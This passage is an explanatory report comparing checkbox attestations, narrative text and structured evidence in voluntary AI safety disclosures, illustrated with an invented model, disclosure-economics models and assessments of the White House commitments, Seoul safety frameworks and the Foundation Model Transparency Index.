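# Checkbox Attestation and Structured Evidence in Voluntary AI Safety Disclosures

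## What is the difference between ticking a box and giving evidence?

A voluntary safety disclosure is a public statement in which a company describes how it deals with the dangers of its products, though no law requires it to. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make many of them. They sign pledges to test their models, publish policies on severe risks, answer questionnaires from international bodies and release reports alongside new models. Developers of self-driving cars have made similar disclosures, and large companies of every kind have reported on their finances and pollution for much longer.

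A company can disclose its AI safety practices by ticking "yes" on a list, writing some paragraphs in its own words, or entering dates, figures and documents in fields that somebody else laid out. Each format gives an outsider very different material for checking whether the company kept a promise. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from the format itself, because the formats that require the most detail tend to come with legal duties, fines and auditors.

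### One promise in four forms

Suppose a company has promised to test its models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It wants to report on this promise for an invented model, M-4.

A *checkbox attestation* is the shortest report a company can make about itself. It is a yes/no or meets/does-not-meet statement, with no supporting detail required. For example, the company ticks a line on a form that reads "Tests models for dangerous abilities before release".

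*Narrative disclosure* is free text in which the company chooses what to say, even if someone else sets the topics. The company might write: "Safety is central to our work. Before releasing M-4, our experts carried out rigorous testing across a range of risk areas, and we continue to refine our methods." This is much longer than a tick but gives hardly any more information. A competitor could use the same passage by changing only the model's name. The passage is *boilerplate*, meaning wording so general that it would fit almost any company in any year.

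A form with set headings can still get vague answers. If it asks for text under "Risks considered", "Test methods" and "Results", the company can write "a range of risk areas", "rigorous expert testing" and "M-4 met our internal standards". Something similar has happened with the reports that AI companies publish with their models, known as model cards or system cards. Researchers proposed a common format for them years ago, and companies adopted it widely. Yet *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that companies are inconsistent in the details they give about their tests, and that many reports omit basic facts about method. Some companies, for instance, say that a model scored above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were.

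*Structured disclosure* means answers in defined fields, such as dates, counts, named systems or set categories, so that readers can compare companies and years. *Structured evidence* also ties each claim to the test result, record or document that supports it. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, is a checklist of such fields for tests of chemical and biological abilities. The table below uses several of its fields for M-4, with invented entries.

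| Field | Structured disclosure | What structured evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | M-4, build of 2 February | Release record showing whether customers received the same build |
| Test | 200 multiple-choice questions on laboratory work with viruses | A sample question with the model's answer; how the authors wrote and marked the questions |
| Dates | Tested 9–13 February, released 12 March | Dated test log |
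| Safeguards during the test | Off | The settings used |
| Result | 61% correct, average of five runs | The score from each run |
| Human comparison | Specialists averaged 68% | Who the specialists were and how the company recruited them |
| Level that would signal danger | 68% or above | A document fixing that level, dated before the test |

Each field prevents a particular kind of vagueness. A company that tests a model only with its safeguards on can make the model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets around them, so STREAM has a field for safeguards. It also has a field for question type, and OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why. OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols called ProtocolQA, but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve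 a test, but a reader who knew only the test's name might compare the score with published results from what is effectively a different test. Fixed fields also let third parties compare reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) did with three reports from spring 2025.

Even a fully completed form has two limits. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could fill in every line about a poor set of questions. Publishing some details in full might also help the people the test is meant to guard against. For these details, STREAM recommends that the company show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its report. The public then receives an attestation again, but it comes from the independent body instead of the company.

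### Five questions to put to a disclosure

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) uses the term "verifiable claims" for falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. Its examples of claims that AI developers make range from "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a general assurance of acting in line with society's interests. An engineer with the right access could check the data claim against the company's records, but it is hard to imagine what record would settle the general assurance.

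Access matters here as much as precision. A *checkable claim*, in the sense needed for public disclosure, is one specific enough that an outsider can say what observation would show it to be false, and can look for it. An employee with the test logs may be able to refute a statement that everyone else has to take on trust. Five questions bring out whether a claim is checkable and how far to rely on it:

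1. What exactly does the company claim?
2. Which system does the claim cover, and at what date?
3. What would show the claim to be false?
4. What evidence does the company point to?
5. Who else has checked the claim, and what follows if it is untrue?

A claim needs exact wording before anyone can check it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a diamond seller and a doctor. Anyone with scales can check the weight the seller states, but nobody can check the doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody knows what "best" means. The doctor would struggle to be more exact, since a full account of his work on ulcers might require teaching the patient four years of medicine. AI companies can make a similar argument about their tests, and one purpose of a form with narrow fields is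 to keep the explanation short.

The tick for M-4 does badly on all five questions. Testing a model with a dozen questions in one afternoon would be enough to make it true. It doesn't specify a model or a date. Only proof that the company ran no tests at all could refute it, and an outsider can't get that proof. The narrative version adds the name of the model. The structured version gives dates, a build and a score, any of which could be wrong. For example, a leaked log showing that testing began on 20 March would refute it.

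Dates deserve more attention because AI companies keep adjusting models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that every audit finding should come with the conditions under which it holds, since an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The same applies to a company's own statements. "We test models before release" may be true of the February build without covering an update in April.

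Evidence should also come with an explicit argument for why it supports the claim. Safety engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries often set out their reasoning as claims, arguments and evidence. Brundage, Avin and colleagues drew inspiration from this scheme, and other researchers have begun to apply it to AI systems. For M-4, the test log supports the claim that the model answered 61% of 200 questions correctly. To conclude that "M-4 would not help an amateur make a weapon", the company must also argue that the questions resemble the real task, that the testers got the best out of the model, and that a model that scores below specialists is harmless in the hands of beginners. That last step looks doubtful, and readers can see this only because the company has written it down.

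### How much a "yes" should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new information, quantifies the difference between a tick and a completed evidence field. How far either signal should change a reader's belief depends on how much more likely it is to come from a company that kept its promise than from one that broke it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) works out the general case. A signal that is equally likely in every state of the world is "neutral" and leaves beliefs unchanged.

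Take some invented numbers. Of 100 companies, 60 comply with the testing promise and 40 do not. All 60 compliant companies tick "yes". So do 90% of the others, because ticking costs nothing and a blank box would look bad. A reader who sees a tick should then believe that the company complies with probability

(0.60 × 1.00) / (0.60 × 1.00 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60 / 0.96 = 62.5%.

The reader began at 60%, so the tick was worth two and a half percentage points.

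Now let the same 100 companies face a field that asks for the dated log and the score from each run. Suppose that 90% of the compliant companies can fill it credibly, and 20% of the others manage to as well, by passing off some unrelated test. A filled field gives

(0.60 × 0.90) / (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 87%.

The gap comes from how much each answer changes the reader's odds, which start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A tick multiplies them by 1.00/0.90, about 1.1, and a filled field multiplies them by 0.90/0.20, which is 4.5.

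Only non-compliant companies leave the box unticked, so a missing tick is conclusive, but just four companies in the hundred leave it out. More companies, 38, leave the evidence field empty, which lowers the reader's belief that a given company tested its models to about 16%. Six of those 38 did test their models but lack presentable records, perhaps because they are small or disorganised. Requiring evidence is unfair to these six, since a tick box would let them report their testing without records.

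A format helps to the extent that honest companies can satisfy it more easily than dishonest ones, so an evidence field is not inherently better than a checkbox. If 90% of the non-compliant companies could fill the field with plausible padding, a filled field would be neutral news in Milgrom's sense, and the reader's belief would stay at 60%. If the threat of a fine deterred all but 20% of the non-compliant companies from ticking the box, a tick alone would raise the reader's belief to 88%, slightly more than the evidence field did.

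### Why silence is not always bad news

In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, companies would disclose bad evidence as well as good, even if no one designed a form for it.

Grossman gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They can also conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. In the general version, the seller names a set of possible qualities that includes the true one, and buyers pay only for the worst quality in the set. A seller who foresees this does best to give the exact quality. Economists call this process unravelling.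 The best sellers disclose their quality to distinguish themselves from the rest. The next best are then the best of those who haven't disclosed, so they have the same reason to do so, and so on down to the worst.

Milgrom reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The phrase "rigorous testing across a range of risk areas" is compatible with any result from reassuring to alarming, so by that standard readers should assume the results were alarming.

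Milgrom's argument works only if the buyer notices that something is missing, which depends partly on the disclosure's format. A form with an empty line marked "score" shows that the test score is missing, whereas three fluent paragraphs on safety can omit it without leaving a visible gap.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), explains that the other conditions are demanding. Disclosure must cost nothing, quality must lie along a single scale, sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the unravelling can stop.

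The effect of disclosure cost is the easiest to quantify. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) take the case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and revealing it exactly costs a company *c*, measured in the same units. A company that reveals quality *x* ends up with *x* − *c*, while readers credit a silent company with the average quality of the silent group. For the company at the threshold, that average is *x*/2. It is indifferent between revealing and staying silent when *x* − *c* = *x*/2, so the threshold is *x* = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, only the bottom fifth of companies stays silent, and at 0.4 the bottom four-fifths does. In the second case, the silent group includes so many decent companies that readers can't hold silence against any particular one.

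Readers, too, are often not suspicious enough of silence. Dranove and Jin mention that restaurants have not usually posted their hygiene scores until a rule required it, apparently without alarming diners. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that players with private information disclosed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough when nothing was disclosed, unless the experimenters gave them repeated feedback. Someone who reads one AI safety report a year, and rarely learns whether it was accurate, does not get that kind of feedback.

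Two more of the obstacles seem likely to matter for AI. First, some companies may not know what their models can do, so a company with worrying results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Second, a whole industry can have a reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. All of them, including any whose cigarettes were less harmful than the rest, were reluctant to discuss long-term harm because the subject itself put customers off.

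### When talk is cheap

Unravelling also depends on nobody lying. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for the opposite case, in which the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot verify it. A ticked box that nobody will check is a fair example.

Cheap talk can be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker will in effect divide the possible facts into bands and report only which band the truth falls in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more informative the talk can be. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything when those interests are identical, but the talk amounts to babbling when they are directly opposed.

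The standard example shows how coarse the bands become. Suppose a company's true level of safety is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the company wants readers to believe a figure that is 0.1 too high. Two words, "limited" and "strong", can then carry some meaning, but only if the dividing line falls at 0.3. Readers who hear "limited" estimate 0.15, the middle of the lower band, and readers who hear "strong" estimate 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Companies below the line choose "limited" and those above it choose "strong", so 70% of companies call themselves strong. A third word would not help, because with that much bias some companies would always gain by choosing a word meant for another band. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers learn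 nothing even from two words.

Most real disclosure falls between the apple seller who cannot lie and the company that can lie without consequence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) joins the two models by giving the speaker a cost of lying, which can be of any size. At zero cost the result is cheap talk, and as the cost grows without limit the result approaches full disclosure. In between, almost everyone exaggerates. Listeners expect this and discount the claims, so a speaker who told the truth would seem worse than it is. Listeners can still tell the weaker speakers apart, but the stronger ones cluster at the highest claims available, which on a yes/no form means "yes".

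### Format apart from duty, penalty and assurance

Kartik's cost of lying comes from the chance that an audit exposes a false report and brings a penalty, the labour of falsifying the report, and people's dislike of lying. A disclosure's format mainly affects the labour. Forging a dated log of 200 answers takes more effort than ticking a box, and probably requires more people to know about the forgery. Audits and penalties can accompany any format, so they need to be accounted for separately.

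Legal duty determines whether a company may stay silent. Grossman distinguished laws that require particular disclosures from antifraud laws, which only forbid lying. A company that volunteers a false statement may therefore still face a fraud claim. Duties also vary in what they demand. Under a comply-or-explain rule, for example, a company must answer but may say that it does not follow the provision. A duty to publish results can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a drug company that must disclose every finding on side effects has a reason to run fewer studies.

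How well penalties deter false statements depends on the format of the disclosure. A fine has little effect on a claim like "rigorous testing", which nobody can prove false, but a company could be fined for falsely stating that it "tested 9–13 February with safeguards off". Heavier penalties on their own might therefore push companies towards vaguer prose. A signed tick-box letter, such as the one US regulators once proposed for self-driving cars, both sets the format and exposes a named official to consequences if the answers are false.

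*Assurance* is a check of the company's statement by an independent party, such as an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the strongest case that better disclosure cannot replace it. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so publishing more will not by itself justify trust. They propose four levels of assurance, and consider the top two out of reach for now. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could itself become a checkbox exercise.

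A simple pass can be informative when an independent body awards it. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US telecommunications agency's report on AI accountability, repeats a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. The public sees this as a tick. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that it can be more useful than an exact score, because a middling company that would refuse to publish "0.55" may apply for a "pass" that it shares with better ones. In their example, with evenly spread quality and an application cost of 0.4, exact grading attracts only the top fifth of companies. A pass mark at 0.5 attracts the top half and cuts the average squared error in readers' estimates from about 0.043 to 0.021. The proof assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly, so it does not apply to a company ticking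 its own box. It does raise a difficulty for designers of voluntary evidence forms, because most companies may not take part if a form requires too much.

The same paper gives a reason for caution about inferring the effect of format directly from existing labels. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental product labels in OECD countries, of which only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five comparable mandatory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Shoppers may well learn more from EnergyGuide, but the two labels differ in legal duty as well as in detail. Governments may also be more willing to mandate a label for something easy to measure, such as energy use, than for something harder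 to measure, such as an AI model's dangerous abilities.

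## What can outsiders check in AI companies' safety pledges and frameworks?

Signing an industry-wide safety pledge is much like ticking a box. A company agrees to the same text as its competitors and need not add anything about its own models. AI companies have made two prominent pledges of this kind to governments.

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight more companies that signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir. Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments cover red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy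 to steal a model. They also cover rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-made pictures and sound, public reporting, research on social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Signatories promised to show how they had met these commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if they reach set levels of danger.

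### Four promises compared

The five questions from the previous section separate these promises quite sharply. The table puts them to two promises from each pledge.

| Promise | What the company must do | System and date | What would show it broken | Evidence, checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Put out one document on severe risks | Its most advanced models; by February 2025 | No document by that date | The document itself; anyone can look; no penalty |
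| Hold back a model that is too dangerous (Seoul) | Not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds | Any advanced model; no end date | Release of a model above a threshold | Depends on how exact the thresholds are and which results the company publishes; no penalty |
| Invest in security (White House) | Spend an unstated amount | Mainly unreleased models; from signing | Proof that the company spent nothing | None required |
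| Protect children (White House) | Make some effort | No system named | Hard to say | None required |

The first promise, to publish a safety framework, is about as easy to check as a voluntary promise can be, because anyone with a web browser could look for the framework once the deadline had passed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed frameworks from twelve companies and named six others that had promised one and published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, which both signed in Seoul, appear in neither group, possibly because observers can disagree about which documents count as frameworks.

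The security promise is much looser. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), lists it as "Investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". Large software companies were spending money on cybersecurity long before 2023, so a signatory could keep this promise without changing anything. The text on children is looser still. Companies "commit generally to" several aims, including "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from generating abuse imagery, keeping young children away from chatbots, or something else.

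The White House text is also unclear about which models it covers. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the three-page document that sets out the commitments, opens with a general duty of companies "to make sure their products are safe", but the July 2023 commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. A company whose next model only equalled GPT-4 could argue that the commitments did not cover it. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. That is easier to identify, but people could still disagree about whether a new model that writes better code and worse essays is more powerful "overall".

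### A checklist made by outsiders

The White House did not publish a test for whether a company had met its voluntary commitments, so outsiders had to write one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, two to seven per commitment. They took the indicators' wording from the commitments, then wrote criteria for a yes.

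For example, signatories had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Another indicator required a company's red-teaming to cover all the risk areas listed in the commitment, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed.

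Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough documentation to show that it had done what the indicator described. It scored 0 if the documentation was too thin or didn't exist, even if the company had done what was described.

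OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13.3%. In the final published version of the paper, the average is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

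The worst results were for protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google evidently met one each, and the other 11 companies met none. That comes to 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%, the figure in the abstract. (The results section prints 22.9%, which doesn't fit the scores it describes.)

Some high scores are less impressive than they look. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, but many got them because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Seven passed Wang and colleagues' indicator on sharing information about risks through such a forum, and only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the one on sharing non-public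 information with the government.

A yes/no score also doesn't distinguish "no" from "not applicable". Wang and colleagues point out that the commitment to protect model weights makes little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models. Such a company probably scored zero because it had no weights to protect, yet a company with no image model got full marks for labeling images. Adding "not applicable" to the checklist would have kept these cases separate.

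Vague promises were hard to score consistently. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently, and the whole group then settled their disagreements. The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people who each said yes at random half the time would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording and the uneven detail in companies' documents. They also chose to score generously. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there.

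### Does a zero mean a broken promise?

Wang and colleagues accept much of the objection that this exercise measures what companies publicize and very little of what they do. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they had done. They may withhold security details to avoid helping thieves, or because a government or another company shares control of the information.

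Wang and colleagues reply that companies made these promises in public, and that most of the companies say they support transparency. They also argue that using only the companies' own documents is fairer, because each company then controls its own score. As for secrecy, at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could say more without endangering anything. Wang and colleagues add that one of the three stated aims of the commitments was to earn public trust, and that promises nobody can check do little to achieve this.

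This is a good defence of grading companies on what they publish, but it doesn't make a zero evidence that a company broke its promise. How much a zero should worry a reader depends on how likely a company that kept the promise would be to publish nothing about it, which varies a great deal between promises.

A company's failure to mention a safety practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies that have it usually say so. Companies have good reason to advertise bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. They have much less reason to describe insider-threat programmes, which are meant to catch disloyal employees. In an invented example, 95% of companies with an AI bug bounty publicise it, 30% of companies with an insider-threat programme do, and no company claims a programme it lacks. A reader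 who starts by giving each programme a 50% chance of existing, and then finds no mention of either, should lower the chance of a bounty to 0.05/1.05, or about 5%, but the chance of an insider-threat programme only to 0.70/1.70, or about 41%.

Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on bounties, and the average score for that commitment was 34.4%. This result got less attention than the one on weights, but it is probably better evidence that companies did not do what they promised.

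Several companies have published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and these mostly confirm that free text is a poor substitute for set fields. Meta counted its public documents on what its models can and can't do as "information sharing", but Wang and colleagues gave points there only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without specifying that the bounty covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues also quote the statement "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which is general enough to apply to any of the 16 companies.

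They prefer a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments next to the actions it has taken. Readers can see which action is supposed to satisfy which commitment and dispute whether it does, though the page doesn't prove that Anthropic has kept its commitments.

### Vague and precise thresholds

The Seoul pledge asked companies to write their own rules, so the companies, rather than governments, had to deal with the problem of wording. Outsiders can check a company's promise to hold back a dangerous model only to the extent that they can check the thresholds in its framework.

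Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, where 0 means that the company doesn't mention the topic and 50% means that it addresses the topic moderately well but with important gaps. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

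Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the scale is deliberately demanding and no AI company has had decades to develop its practices. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median, and this figure better indicates what is feasible today.

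The companies did particularly poorly at setting numerical thresholds, with eight of the twelve scoring 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues give "meaningful uplift" as a typical example of what companies write instead. "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone attempting something harmful. If a company asked beginners to carry out a laboratory procedure, 22% might succeed using the internet alone and 30% with the model's help. The company could decide after seeing the result whether eight percentage points was meaningful, and an outsider with the full test data could not prove it wrong. If the framework had set the limit at five points, the same data would show that the model had exceeded it.

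OpenAI offers one of the few numerical thresholds, for models that speed up AI research. The danger level is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. If such a step took ten months in 2024 (an invented figure), the threshold would be two months. Someone with OpenAI's development records could work out whether the company had crossed it, though "equivalent" and "several" leave some room for argument. Outsiders see only release dates, which depend on marketing and safety testing as well as the speed of research. They can't fully check this precise threshold until OpenAI publishes the underlying times or lets an auditor see them.

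A limit can also be precise about severity but omit probability. xAI sets its limit for misuse at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack. Deaths and damages are easy to count, but only after a catastrophe. A useful limit would also state how probable such an event may become before the company acts. None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

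The security sections, which cover what the White House pledge described only as "investments", show the same contrast. xAI writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0% for its security measures. Amazon fills nearly three pages and scored 74%. It names its encryption method and a key-management service certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard that outside laboratories test products against. Outsiders can look up a named certification, and Amazon evidently did not think naming it would help an attacker. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that companies can say more about security than most do.

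Some promises in the frameworks would be easy to check if companies also published the dates of their tests. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Anthropic scored full marks for specifying both a time interval and an amount of additional computing after which it will test again. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less because they commit to no regular schedule. On stopping development, OpenAI writes that it will "halt further development" at its most critical level. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" under certain conditions, a promise that would be hard to break because it doesn't commit xAI to act.

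The complaint about publicity is weaker here, because a framework is a public promise and Stelling and colleagues set out to grade its wording. But a company could still score well by describing a process that works badly or by making promises that it then ignores, and critics have accused some companies of departing from their frameworks. The scores also depend on what graders count. Meta (21%) beat Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, whereas AI Lab Watch, a site that also counts research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

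Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks are currently better for helping companies develop their own practices than for holding them to account. California's SB-53 may change how much the wording matters. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that has promised only to act "as appropriate" will find it much easier to defend itself than one that has promised a test every three months.

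Later assessments have used broader measures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes a semiannual ranking called the AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored highest in the July 2026 edition, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reported that seven independent experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of six domains. The index covers other subjects besides safety frameworks, so its results can't show whether frameworks have become more precise since Stelling and colleagues read them. Anthropic, for example, replaced its framework in February 2026, after they had scored it.

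### What happens when outsiders supply the form

For the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers at Stanford and other universities ask companies to respond to each of 100 items, rather than grading only what the companies have already published. The items cover how a company builds its main model (34), the model itself (30), and what happens after release (36). They include safety, but also other matters such as training data and energy use.

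Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory answer. Two researchers independently award 1 or 0, and the company's score is the total. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% when scoring the White House commitments. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both projects, so the better agreement is probably partly due to the index's clearer definitions. Companies then had a week to respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised scores by almost ten points on average.

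The average score in 2025 was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The researchers had also rewritten the test, so the lower average may not mean that the industry became much more secretive in a year. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revisions, splits or mergers of old ones and 55 were new. Stanford HAI gave a similar caveat when it announced the fall in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

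Many of the revisions made points harder to earn. Under the old capabilities indicator, a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. Wan and colleagues complain that this rewarded answers as uninformative as "text generation". The new indicator requires the company to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company could therefore give the same answer in both years and score 1 in 2024 but 0 in 2025 without becoming less open.

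The mix of companies also changed, as did the way the researchers gathered information. In 2024 every company prepared its own report. In 2025 only 7 of the 13 did, and the researchers compiled the other 6 reports from public sources.

Some of the decline was real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Some companies also withdrew earlier disclosures. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither disclosed this in 2025. These withdrawals are much stronger evidence of decline than the drop in the average score. The latest edition listed on the index's official page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), is from December 2025.

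The earlier change, from 2023 to 2024, is better evidence of the effect of format. The researchers used the same 100 indicators in both years. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked the companies to fill in a report covering each indicator, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company scored in both years published something new, though no law required it. The structured request seems to have prompted companies to disclose facts that they were willing to share but had not published.

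The format is only part of the explanation. The 2023 ranking attracted press coverage, which gave companies that did badly a reason to improve. Companies that agree to fill in a report may also be more open to begin with. The 2025 data allow a rough check on this. Companies that prepared their own reports scored around twice as much as the rest. The gap was much smaller, 4.6 points against 3.5, on six indicators where a company can score only if it has already released something publicly, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. So the companies that filled in the form were somewhat more open anyway, but this seems to explain only part of the difference.

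Some of the zeros for weight security in the White House study may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of safeguards. In the 2025 index, 8 of the 13 companies gave a sufficient answer when asked how they prevent theft of their models. Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to new disclosures that the index prompted. A company that can describe its safeguards as soon as it is asked may well have had them all along. However, some of these companies may have introduced theirs only recently, and the two studies cover different companies and use different criteria.

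In 2025 the researchers added an example answer to each indicator in the template. The answers became more uniform and addressed the required points more directly, and IBM's followed the examples almost exactly. Companies can still give boilerplate answers on a form like this. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic repeated the statement that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google declined to answer 30, but gave specific reasons for some, such as the risk that figures on computing power would help competitors reconstruct its methods. Even Anthropic's repeated statement is somewhat useful, because readers can see exactly where information is missing and count how often the statement appears.

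The main drawback of asking for so much is that companies can refuse. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024. In 2025, the researchers approached 23 companies and received 7 reports. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

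## What happened when AI companies answered a common questionnaire?

Researchers write the questions and grade the answers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) also asks every company the same questions, but nobody grades the answers. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the process at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima and later endorsed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire in 2024 and launched the final version in February 2025.

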